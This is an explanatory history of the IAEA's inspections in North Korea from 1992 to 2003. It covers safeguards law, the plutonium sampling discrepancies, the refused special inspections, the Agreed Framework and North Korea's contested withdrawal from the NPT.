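# The IAEA and North Korea: inspections, withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the limits of enforcement

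## What the IAEA may do, and how North Korea came under inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. It promotes civil uses of nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), opened its main nuclear programme to those inspectors in May 1992. Within a year, the agency's governing board had found the country in breach of its obligations. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency was never able to verify the country's first declaration of its nuclear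 material.

Much of this history turns on what the law let the agency do, which was less than the word "inspector" suggests.

### The Treaty's bargain

The Treaty took effect in March 1970. Its text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divides members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. In Article I, they promise not to hand over their weapons or help others build them. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises, in Article II, not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and provides for access to equipment and know-how, while Article VI commits all members to negotiate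 in good faith towards disarmament.

Article III requires a non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, the agency's system of accounts and inspections, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The Treaty has no inspectors of its own, so each state signs a separate safeguards agreement with the agency. Negotiations must begin by the day the state joins, and the agreement must be in force within eighteen months of their start. Article III sets no penalty for missing that deadline.

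### What a safeguards agreement allows

North Korea's agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), follows the standard model. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and sends the agency an initial report listing all of it. Inspectors then check the accounts against what they find. They may examine records, make their own measurements, obtain samples and use seals and surveillance equipment. The aim is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" in time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, gives that figure in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for the UN's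 disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

The agreement provides for three kinds of inspection, with very different rights of access.

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc (Article 71) | To check the initial report and any changes since | Any location where the initial report, or inspections connected with it, point to nuclear material | At least a week |
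| Routine (Article 72) | To check later reports against records and material | Only "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed, plus the records | 24 hours for plants and stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%; otherwise a week, with some visits unannounced |
| Special (Article 73) | To settle doubts when the state's information and explanations are inadequate | Additional places or information, "in agreement with" the state | As soon as possible after consultations |

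Only a special inspection can cover a place that the state has not declared and where no earlier inspection has pointed to nuclear material. It also depends more on the state's consent than any other kind of inspection. Under Article 77, the agency and the state must consult at once, and a disagreement over access can go to the agency's Board of Governors or to a panel of three arbitrators. If the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", Article 18 lets it call on the state to act without delay, whether or not arbitration is under way. The state then has a legal duty to open the site, but the agreement provides no way to gain access if it still refuses.

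Inspectors check whether a state's initial report is correct, meaning that the items listed are what the state says they are, and complete, meaning that nothing is left out. Completeness is much harder to establish because the evidence has to come from outside the report.

Writers disagree about how far the standard agreement covered completeness in 1992. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, say it focused on correctness and associate completeness with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the agency introduced in 1997, though they accept that special inspections of undeclared sites were already possible. Carlson (2020), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, argues in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* that the standard agreement already gave the agency authority to investigate undeclared locations. The agreement's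 text supports Carlson's reading, since Article 2 gives the agency "the right and the obligation" to see that safeguards cover all the state's nuclear material. The IAEA report of 1993 also describes inspectors assessing the completeness of North Korea's declaration from the first visits.

The IAEA's right to inspect did not give it the means to find a clandestine plant. That usually takes intelligence capabilities the agency lacks, Heinonen notes in the UNIDIR study, so it relies partly on what governments choose to share. In 1992 it was also under pressure to do better because it had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

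### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding charter, inspectors report a state's breach of its agreement to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

The state can obstruct this process before it starts. Under Article 9 of the safeguards agreement, the agency needs the state's consent to each inspector by name, and the state may withdraw that consent later. The state also issues the visas. If it repeatedly refuses inspectors, the matter goes to the Board "with a view to its taking appropriate action", so diplomats decide how to respond. The state can also deny inspectors access once they arrive.

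According to the UNIDIR study, IAEA staff classify a mismatch between a plant's records and an inspector's observations as a "discrepancy". If it involves a significant quantity of material, it becomes a possible "anomaly" and goes to the Director General. A refusal of access is also an anomaly. In either case the state first gets a chance to explain, which can take months. Under the Statute, the Director General must then transmit any report of non-compliance, but staff have some latitude in how they word it. In reports on Iran in 2003, they wrote of "failures to report" and left it to the Board to use the word "non-compliance".

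The Board has 35 member states, each with one vote. It settles most questions other than the budget by a simple majority of those present and voting, and no member has a veto. So the member governments, not the inspectors, decide by majority whether a breach has occurred.

Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report any non-compliance it finds to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Article 19 of the safeguards agreement is looser, providing that the Board "may" report when the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. Heinonen concludes that reporting is in practice at the Board's discretion, and the cases in the UNIDIR study support this. Of the eight that had come before the Board by 2020, four went to the Security Council for action, two went "for information purposes only", and two did not go at all. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September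 2005 but did not decide to report the finding until February 2006.

The Board has some penalties of its own, but they have little effect on a state that builds its own reactors. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of equipment, and recommend that the agency's full membership suspend the state's privileges by a two-thirds vote.

Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and a referral does not oblige it to act. The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains that a substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member (China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States) votes against it. A permanent member with reservations can abstain and let a resolution pass. This is the first stage in the process at which one government alone can protect the accused state from any penalty.

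The agency may never enter a site against a state's will. Article XII of the Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" relevant to safeguarded material, but Article III.D makes the agency's activities subject to "the sovereign rights of States", and the safeguards agreement narrows access to the categories in the table above. According to the UNIDIR study, the agency has neither the authority nor the means to prevent a diversion physically. Peh and Park go further and argue that neither the Treaty nor the agency was designed for enforcement; their purpose is to detect violations so that others can act.

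### The right to leave

A state can also end the process by leaving the Treaty. Article X gives every member a right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", and sets these conditions:

- The state must decide that there have been "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty".
- It must also decide that those events have put at risk "the supreme interests of its country".
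- It must give three months' notice to all other members and to the Security Council, with a statement of the events in question.

The article leaves the deciding to the withdrawing state and names no body to approve its reasons.

Under Article 26, the safeguards agreement lasts only as long as North Korea is a party to the Treaty. On this wording, the agency's rights under the agreement end when North Korea's withdrawal takes effect. The agency's position in 1993 was that those rights continue through the three months of notice. The agency cannot rule on whether a state has validly left because, according to the IAEA fact sheet, it is not a party to the Treaty.

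### How a reactor makes plutonium

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction, and about 0.7% uranium-235, which does. In a reactor, uranium-235 atoms split and release neutrons, some of which split more uranium-235 and keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 absorbs others and becomes uranium-239, which decays within days, by way of neptunium, into plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb-makers want. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of the plutonium becomes heavier isotopes such as plutonium-240, so the mix of isotopes is a rough record of the fuel's time there. The plutonium is inside intensely radioactive fuel rods, and extracting it is called reprocessing. Operators let the fuel cool, remove its metal casing, dissolve it in nitric acid and use solvents to draw off the plutonium and uranium. This leaves a highly radioactive liquid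 containing traces of plutonium, whose mix of isotopes should match that of the plutonium extracted from the same batch. Inspectors with samples of both can therefore test a state's account of what it did.

### North Korea joins, and delays

North Korea's nuclear programme began with Soviet help. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) traces it to training agreements in the 1950s and a Soviet promise in 1959 to supply a research reactor, which probably started up in 1967 at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre. North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974. Three years later it accepted safeguards on the research reactor and a small experimental assembly, under an older type of agreement that covers only the items it names.

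From 1979 North Korea built its own reactors. It chose a design that uses graphite to slow the neutrons and runs on natural uranium, which the country mines, so it needed neither enrichment plants nor foreign fuel. The first such reactor, with an electrical output of 5 megawatts (5 MW(e)), began operating in 1986. The 1977 agreement did not cover any of this.

North Korea had stayed out of the Treaty, calling it "unequal and discriminatory", but it wanted Soviet power reactors, and Moscow made joining the Treaty a condition of supplying them. The International Peace Institute puts the number of reactors at two, while Peh and Park put it at four and add that Washington was pressing Moscow in turn. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an extract from a history that the agency published, describes the condition only as widely reported. North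 Korea joined on 12 December 1985 but never received the reactors.

North Korea's eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement ran out in mid-1987. It still had no agreement and set political conditions for one, including that inspections in North Korea be matched by inspections of American bases in South Korea. In June 1990 the minister William Waldegrave told the British Parliament that North Korea was the only party to the Treaty with significant nuclear facilities and no safeguards agreement (Hansard, 1990). Criticism grew at the Treaty's review conference that year and at IAEA meetings, but it had no effect.

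The historian Sergey Radchenko, whom Peh and Park quote, thinks Kim Il Sung, the country's leader, held out for so long because he meant to sell compliance "at as high a price as possible", with direct talks with the United States among his demands. That fits the demand about American bases. It is harder to say what finally made North Korea sign, because several pressures came together. The Board approved the text of an agreement on 12 September 1991. That autumn the United States decided to withdraw its tactical nuclear weapons. *North Korea Nukes*, in The Christian Science Monitor, argued in November that this undercut any excuse for delay. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Georgii Kunadze, meanwhile threatened to stop arms sales, oil and nuclear cooperation. North Korea signed on 30 January 1992, and the agreement took effect on 10 April, nearly five years late.

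The initial report, which arrived on 4 May, contained what Fischer calls "some surprises". Officially, the agency had known only of the research reactor and the experimental assembly. The report added the 5 MW(e) reactor, a fuel fabrication plant, and two larger reactors under construction, of 50 MW(e) at Yongbyon and 200 MW(e) at nearby Taechon. Fischer compares all three to the reactors in which Britain made plutonium for its first warheads, and estimates that the 50 MW(e) unit could produce 40 to 50 kilograms a year, enough for five to ten weapons. The report also listed a "radiochemical laboratory" at Yongbyon, actually a reprocessing plant, on which work had begun around 1987. When the report arrived, the 5 MW(e) reactor had been running for about six years without inspection, and the agency would have to reconstruct its operating history from records and samples.

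## The undeclared plutonium and the refused inspection, 1992 to June 1994

In its initial report of 4 May 1992, and in talks with the agency that month, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium at the Radiochemical Laboratory only once, in the spring of 1990. It said that it had extracted about 90 grams, roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity, from damaged fuel rods from the 5 MW(e) reactor. By July the agency had results that did not fit this account.

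Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, had toured the plant in mid-May. During the visit a North Korean official publicly admitted for the first time that the country had made plutonium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Says It Made Plutonium*. Blix told the Security Council, in a briefing the IAEA (1993) published, that he had asked whether there had been a pilot plant. The officials said there had not, and that they had separated a few grams of plutonium from research-reactor fuel in the 1970s and then gone straight to building the Radiochemical Laboratory. They also invited the agency to visit any site in the country, declared or not.

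### What the samples showed

Albright (1994) reports in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that inspectors collected separated plutonium, liquid waste, and swipes from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. The operators had no ready way to draw the most radioactive waste, so they had to improvise, and they later said this exposed some of them to excessive radiation. The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples with a technique developed for the inspections in Iraq. The technique can detect a few femtograms of plutonium (a femtogram is a millionth of a billionth of a gram).

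One test dated the plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly separated plutonium has almost none, and the amount then grows at a known rate. If P is the plutonium-241 now in a sample and A the americium-241, the sample started with P + A, because each lost plutonium atom has become an americium atom. (Americium's own decay is slow enough to ignore.) With a decay constant λ, the time t since separation follows from:

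P = (P + A) × e^(−λt), and therefore A/P = e^(λt) − 1

Plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.3 years, so λ is about 0.0485 per year. The table illustrates the formula with three hypothetical samples from mid-1992 rather than the agency's measurements.

| Ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 | Time since separation | Date of separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 year | 1991 |
| 0.10 | 2 years | 1990 |
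| 0.16 | 3 years | 1989 |

All the plutonium separated in a single campaign has the same age, but the agency's measurements pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Mixing cannot explain these results. A blend of old and new plutonium gives an age between the two, so plutonium separated only in 1990 cannot look older than that. A blend of plutonium from 1989 and 1991 could look as if it had been separated in 1990, but North Korea had itself declared a campaign in that year.

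Albright acknowledges a weakness in the method. The operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other and so distorted the ages. The agency therefore took samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents and found the same kind of inconsistency.

Dating also cannot show whether new fuel went into the plant each time, because purifying old plutonium again would reset its measured age. The second test addressed that question by comparing the isotopes in the plutonium with those in the waste. The share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the declared product, so they could not all have come from one batch. Blix told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were "like two gloves which don't match". There had to be other plutonium that matched the waste and other waste that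 matched the declared plutonium. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which implied a larger plutonium yield.

North Korea responded to some of these findings by saying that waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. It said the control rods had reduced the reaction on one side of the core. It supplied few operating records to support these claims. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought that North Korea's account of the reactor could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements.

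### Grams or kilograms

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. Isotope ratios are the same in a speck as in a kilogram, so they indicate when the plutonium was separated and how long the fuel had been in the reactor, but not how much fuel went through the plant. The inspectors had two explanations that fitted the data. If North Korea had reprocessed extra fuel from the small research reactor, the undeclared amount was at most a few tens of grams. If it had taken extra fuel from the 5 MW(e) reactor, the amount could be several kilograms. So the agency's official wording, which its officials used in Pyongyang in January 1993, was that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms".

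A much more definite figure is in circulation. Peh and Park write that IAEA officials estimated 7 to 14 kilograms of separated plutonium. They cite Albright, who in fact gives the range as his own upper estimate, for plutonium in fuel that North Korea might have unloaded. The reasoning runs as follows:

- American officials said that the reactor had shut down for some time in 1989. Defense Secretary Les Aspin put it at 100 days, and another official later said it was closer to 70.
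- Judging by similar British reactors, 70 days was long enough to remove at least half of the 50-tonne core.
- The agency's samples contained about 2.25 to 2.5% plutonium-240. Fuel irradiated to that level holds 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium per tonne.
- Between 25 and 50 tonnes of such fuel would therefore contain about 7 to 14 kilograms, of which a plant recovering 90% would extract 6 to 13.

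Only the third step is based on the agency's measurements. Nobody outside North Korea knew whether the operators had unloaded fuel during the shutdown, and Albright calls any estimate of the amount highly uncertain. At the low end, North Korea's declaration required only about 70 of some 8,000 rods. Albright also warns that such estimates may run high because no analyst wants to underestimate a bomb programme. The worst-case estimate changed little afterwards. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid 2005* puts it at 8 to 9 kilograms of plutonium from the 5 MW(e) reactor. That would be about one significant quantity, and the agency could not determine whether it existed.

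### Two suspected waste sites

The best way to determine how much fuel North Korea had reprocessed would have been to find, sample and measure the waste. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which needs purpose-built storage.

In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials briefly visit two places at Yongbyon. The officials dismissed one as unrelated to nuclear work. The other, about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory, appeared to be a one-storey building under military control, with some military equipment inside. American satellite photographs, which reached the agency that autumn, showed the building at an earlier stage, with two storeys. Someone had since banked earth around the lower storey. Albright says the photographs also showed two trenches running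 from the laboratory to the building, as if for pipes.

Other photographs showed a second site, which the officials had not visited. It had the same layout as a waste store the agency knew from Tuwaitha in Iraq. Earth now covered the site, the road to it was gone, and there were newly planted trees and shrubs. The nearby waste store that North Korea had declared was new and hardly used.

To avoid a confrontation, Blix first asked to see both sites under North Korea's standing invitation, at a meeting in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December. The agency had never demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site, and an informal visit seemed easier for North Korea to accept. The North Koreans did not refuse outright, but they said taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal". The agency still had no access after two more months of telexes, a mission to Pyongyang and a sixth round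 of inspections. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of the two sites, along with records of past operations and waste disposal.

North Korea objected mainly that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. Its government argued that if it gave way, the United States would "demand the opening of one military site today and another tomorrow". The fear had some basis, since North Korea regarded itself as still at war with the United States, which was supplying the photographs. But both sites were inside a nuclear research centre, and the agency offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets as long as it could still take samples. The agency held that a state cannot exempt a place from inspection by calling it military or by putting military equipment in it.

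North Korea also objected to the source of the photographs. A memorandum in Pak's *Letter dated 21 April 1994 from the Permanent Representative* (1994), which North Korea's UN ambassador sent to the Security Council, calls the pictures forgeries and argues that neither the Statute nor the safeguards agreement provides for the use of another country's intelligence. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the initial report, so it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be. The agreement supports the agency, because it allowed a special inspection if North Korea's own information was inadequate, and the inconsistencies had emerged in July, before the pictures arrived. If the pictures were forged, a visit with sampling equipment would have been the obvious way to show it.

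North Korea also accused the agency's staff of taking America's side. In the memorandum, it complained that they had conducted more than 100 rounds of inspections in other countries without objecting to evident weapons programmes, yet demanded a special inspection in North Korea after only six. It also complained that they had ignored its request for inspections of American nuclear bases in South Korea. Blix called the charge of partiality unfair, and the Board declared its "full confidence" in him and his staff. The agency had no power to inspect the bases, because the Treaty does not oblige a nuclear-weapon state to open its weapons sites to inspectors.

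### Non-compliance and the first notice of withdrawal

The Board took up the request in closed session from 22 February and saw the satellite pictures. On 25 February it decided, without a vote, that access was "essential and urgent", which triggered North Korea's duty under Article 18 to open the sites. It told Blix to report back within a month. (Fischer says that North Korea had three months to comply, but the resolution contains no such term.)

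North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors. The United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a joint military exercise they had suspended before the inspections began, and North Korea had declared a "state of semi-war". On 12 March it announced its withdrawal from the Treaty, citing the exercise and the Board's resolution as threats to its supreme interests. Peh and Park interpret the announcement as a manufactured crisis, meant to bring Washington into direct talks. Blix answered the same day that the safeguards agreement was still in force. On 16 March North Korea refused all inspection teams. By the end of the month it was offering to "consult" about the agreement, but it would not discuss a special inspection.

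On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. The IAEA report to the Security Council bases the finding of non-compliance on North Korea's refusal to give access to the two sites and the additional information, and to allow ordinary ad hoc inspections. The Board did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium, or say how much was missing. Refusing access was enough for a referral, so North Korea could not avoid one by withholding the evidence.

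Blix told the UN Security Council that the agency needed its backing where a state resisted inspection. The Council responded on 11 May 1993 with Resolution 825, which passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to honour the Treaty and comply with its safeguards agreement, asked Blix to continue consulting, and urged other governments to encourage a positive response. It imposed no sanctions, but North Korea's atomic energy minister still called it "a grave encroachment" on national sovereignty and an obstacle to the consultations it requested.

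Direct talks with the United States achieved more. On 11 June 1993, one day before its withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea announced in a joint statement with Washington that it was suspending the "effectuation" of its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

Article X of the Treaty does not mention suspending a notice of withdrawal, and the two sides drew opposite conclusions from this. North Korea claimed a "unique status", neither fully inside the Treaty nor outside it. It argued that the safeguards agreement had been effectively suspended since 12 June and that it owed the agency only "continuity of safeguards", meaning enough access to keep cameras and seals working. It pointed out that the agency had accepted limited visits on those terms. The agency held that a state remains a party, with all its obligations, until its withdrawal takes effect. Article 26 of the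 agreement supports this position. The agency did not give up its right to a full inspection by accepting a partial one to preserve some information.

In practice, North Korea's version prevailed. Inspectors who came in May and August 1993 could do little more than service equipment. At talks in Pyongyang in September, North Korea demanded that the agency apologise, rescind its resolutions and call the responsible staff to account, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993). By December Blix was reporting that safeguards no longer gave "any meaningful assurance" even about the declared sites.

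In February 1994 the IAEA and North Korea agreed on a list of inspection activities for all seven declared facilities. When inspectors arrived in March, North Korea stopped them from taking swipe samples around the glove boxes and from mapping gamma radiation at parts of the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea wrote in its memorandum that the samples would have let the agency "frame up" new inconsistencies. The inspectors also found broken seals and, to their surprise, a nearly complete second reprocessing line. North Korea later allowed some of the blocked work as "a special exception", in view of its talks with the United States.

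### The reactor fuel

The fuel in the 5 MW(e) reactor was the one large body of evidence left. North Korea said that, apart from the damaged rods, this was the original load from 1986. If so, the rods should show about eight years of irradiation. If the operators had replaced the core in 1989, the rods would show only about five, and the agency would know that a whole load of fuel was unaccounted for.

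The test depended on knowing where each rod had been in the core, which held about 7,700 rods in 812 vertical channels. A rod at the centre received several times as much irradiation as one near the edge, so a lightly irradiated rod might be a recent one from the centre or an old one from the edge. The agency wanted to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions as they came out, and measure them later. It had explained these requirements to North Korea in February 1993.

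On 12 May 1994 North Korea informed the agency that it had begun unloading the fuel. The agency called this a serious violation, sent inspectors and asked for a pause. North Korea let the inspectors watch but not select rods. It offered to let the agency sample the rods later, in the storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the core they had come from. The agency refused. On 27 May Blix warned that almost half the fuel was out and that the chance to secure the right rods would be "lost within days", as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* reported.

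North Korea had said the unloading would take two months. It took little more than one, because the operators worked around the clock with a second unloading machine that Western intelligence had not known about. On 30 May the president of the Security Council urged North Korea to preserve the possibility of measurement. The agency proposed three ways of doing so and, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), found no technical or safety reason against any of them. North Korea accepted none of them, and in early June Blix reported that the opportunity had gone and that the loss was "irreversible".

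The agency had now lost its means of checking the reactor's history, and the two waste sites were still closed to inspectors. The unloaded fuel was also a new danger. Albright estimates that it contained 25 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 8, enough for four or five weapons if North Korea reprocessed it. Inspectors could still see that the fuel was in the pond.

The United States broke off its talks and began to seek UN sanctions. China and Japan opposed them, and Washington turned to a plan for imposing them in stages. North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. On 10 June the Board suspended all non-medical assistance to North Korea, worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea left the agency on 13 June and declared that the inspectors would "have nothing to do any further in our country".

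North Korea's withdrawal from the agency did not end its safeguards agreement or require the inspectors to leave. Former US President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in mid-June and met Kim Il Sung. North Korea then let the inspectors stay at Yongbyon to watch the reactor and the spent fuel while it negotiated with Washington. The resulting agreement of October 1994 ended the crisis.

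## From the Agreed Framework to withdrawal and the loss of access, October 1994 to 2026

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. The IAEA did not sign it, but its inspectors had to monitor how it was carried out. Under the text in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), North Korea would shut down and later dismantle its graphite reactors and the plants that served them. The United States would organise a consortium to build two light-water reactors in North Korea, with a combined output of about 2,000 MW(e), and would supply heavy oil until the first was finished. Light-water reactors need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to buy abroad, giving its suppliers some influence over how it used the reactors.

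The two sides' duties fell due in stages.

| When | The United States | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Gives assurances on the reactors and the oil | Puts the freeze fully into effect and lets the IAEA monitor it |
| Within three months | Begins oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year; eases trade barriers | Eases trade barriers |
| Within six months | Makes "best efforts" to conclude a supply contract for the reactors | Once there is a contract, accepts ad hoc and routine inspections at facilities outside the freeze |
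| When a "significant portion" of the reactor project is complete | Delivers key nuclear components, but only after North Korea complies | Complies fully with its safeguards agreement, including any step the IAEA thinks necessary to check the initial report |
| When the reactor project is complete (target date 2003) | Has provided both reactors | Finishes dismantling its graphite reactors |

The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons, and both sides agreed to move towards normal relations. Clinton (1994), in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, pledged to use the "full powers of my office" to arrange the financing and construction. But the deal was an executive agreement, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* notes that the administration could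 not carry it out without Congress.

The fourth stage mattered most to the agency. In February 1993 the Board had called access to the two suspected waste sites "essential and urgent", but under the deal the full check of the initial report would wait until the reactor project was well advanced. A defence of the deal from the Federation of American Scientists (1996) argues that this delay provided leverage, because if the agency asked for special inspections and North Korea refused, the reactor project would stop before any nuclear components arrived.

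### What the inspectors could check

The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously from November 1994 to December 2002, according to its *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024). They monitored five facilities: the 5 MW(e) reactor, the Radiochemical Laboratory, the fuel fabrication plant and the two unfinished reactors. On 28 November 1994 the agency announced that construction had halted and the facilities were not operating, as the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022* (2022) records.

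The inspectors could therefore tell that North Korea was making no plutonium at these plants, but not how much it had made before they arrived. The agency regarded the monitoring as only part of what the safeguards agreement required, and its staff met North Korean officials about twice a year to discuss the rest. According to the IAEA fact sheet, the two sides held 17 rounds of these talks without progress on any key issue. The talks at first dealt mainly with preserving the evidence. In September 2000 the agency calculated that it would need three to four years to verify the initial report, and North Korea would not discuss a programme of work.

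The freeze also did not help the agency look for nuclear work elsewhere. In 1998 the United States suspected that North Korea had an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ni, and it negotiated access for itself. The talks stalled for a time over what compensation North Korea would receive. An American team visited in May 1999 and found no evidence of nuclear activity, and a second visit a year later showed no changes.

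### For and against the deal

The most lasting gain was the halt to construction of the two unfinished reactors, which would have made far more plutonium each year than the 5 MW(e) reactor. The IAEA reported in 2024 that work on both had stopped under the Agreed Framework and never restarted. While the reprocessing plant was idle, North Korea also could not extract the plutonium in the fuel it had unloaded in 1994. *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Mutalov, 2025) reports that most observers credit the deal with closing the plutonium route to a bomb while it lasted.

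The Agreed Framework did not close the other route to a bomb, enriching uranium until it is mostly uranium-235, which requires neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant. Mutalov dates a secret North Korean enrichment programme to the late 1990s and considers the failure to detect it a flaw in the deal. The Framework addressed enrichment only indirectly, through North Korea's promise to take steps to implement its 1992 declaration with South Korea. Both countries had renounced enrichment plants in that declaration, but the Framework provided for no inspections to check this.

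The deal also tied the agency's work to a construction project that ran years late. The consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), did not sign the main building contract until December 1999. Its officials blamed legal and financial difficulties, and the tension after North Korea launched a rocket over Japan in August 1998. Builders poured the first concrete for a reactor on 7 August 2002.

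By then a deadlock was close. Under the schedule that North Korea received in April 2002, the first key nuclear components would arrive in mid-2005. If verification took three to four years, it had to begin between mid-2001 and mid-2002 to finish in time. North Korea attended its last technical meeting with the agency in November 2001, and the agency tried throughout 2002 to arrange another. Even without a dispute over enrichment, the reactors would have been delayed further or the United States would have had to give up its condition that verification come first.

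### The collapse, October 2002 to February 2003

On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a "programme to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons" in talks earlier that month with James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state. The IAEA faxed Pyongyang on 17 and 18 October to ask for information and propose a meeting, but received no reply. On 14 November KEDO concluded that North Korea had violated the Agreed Framework and announced that it would suspend oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment.

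The Board met on 28 November. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as Director General, reported that inspectors had started work in Iraq the day before, under a new Security Council resolution that gave them immediate access to every site. ElBaradei was still waiting for North Korea to answer a letter.

The next day the Board unanimously adopted a resolution, which the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting, Vienna, November 28-29* reproduces. The resolution insisted that North Korea reply and urged it to open all relevant facilities. The agency had only reports of an enrichment programme, so the resolution said conditionally that such a programme "would constitute a violation" of the safeguards agreement. Members drew different lessons from the vote. The US State Department said it proved that North Korea's dispute was with the whole international community rather than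 with Washington. Russia's foreign ministry called for the Agreed Framework to be implemented "unconditionally" and for direct talks between Washington and Pyongyang.

North Korea's foreign minister, Paek Nam Sun, rejected the resolution as unfair. On 12 December the head of the country's atomic energy department wrote to ElBaradei that North Korea would lift the freeze the next day because oil deliveries had stopped. ElBaradei asked it to leave the seals and cameras alone until experts could arrange a return to normal safeguards. On 22 December North Korea began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out of the country for the first time.

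The Board gave North Korea another chance to comply on 6 January 2003, warning that it would otherwise be in further non-compliance. Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the Treaty, effective 11 January. On 12 February the Board declared it in further non-compliance and referred the matter to the Security Council.

### Was the withdrawal valid?

Article X requires three months' notice, and North Korea gave one day's. It argued as follows:

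1. Its announcement of 12 March 1993 was a valid notice of withdrawal.
2. On 11 June 1993 it suspended that notice but did not cancel it.
3. The time that had already passed still counted in 2003.
4. Only one day of the three months therefore remained.

(Mutalov puts the elapsed time at 89 days, as if three months were always 90. By the calendar it was 91 days out of 92, which also leaves one.)

The first step depends on whether North Korea's reasons in 1993 met Article X, which requires the "extraordinary events" to relate to the subject matter of the Treaty. North Korea had cited the Team Spirit exercise and the Board's demand for access. Mutalov argues that military drills are unrelated to the subject of the Treaty, especially as the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. This is persuasive, though North Korea could reply that the exercise involved a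 nuclear-armed state. The Board's demand was certainly related to the Treaty, since Article III requires safeguards, but a state that has accepted inspections can hardly call a request for one extraordinary. Mutalov answers that North Korea should have taken its complaint to the agency, and adds that the agency was scrutinising it more closely because of an earlier finding of breach. But the Board made that finding on 1 April 1993, nearly three weeks after North Korea gave notice.

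Lawyers also disagree about who may judge a state's reasons for withdrawing. Article X applies if the state "decides" that such events have occurred, and some take this to mean that nobody else can review the decision. Others hold that the state must decide in good faith and within the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words, so other parties or the Security Council may question the decision.

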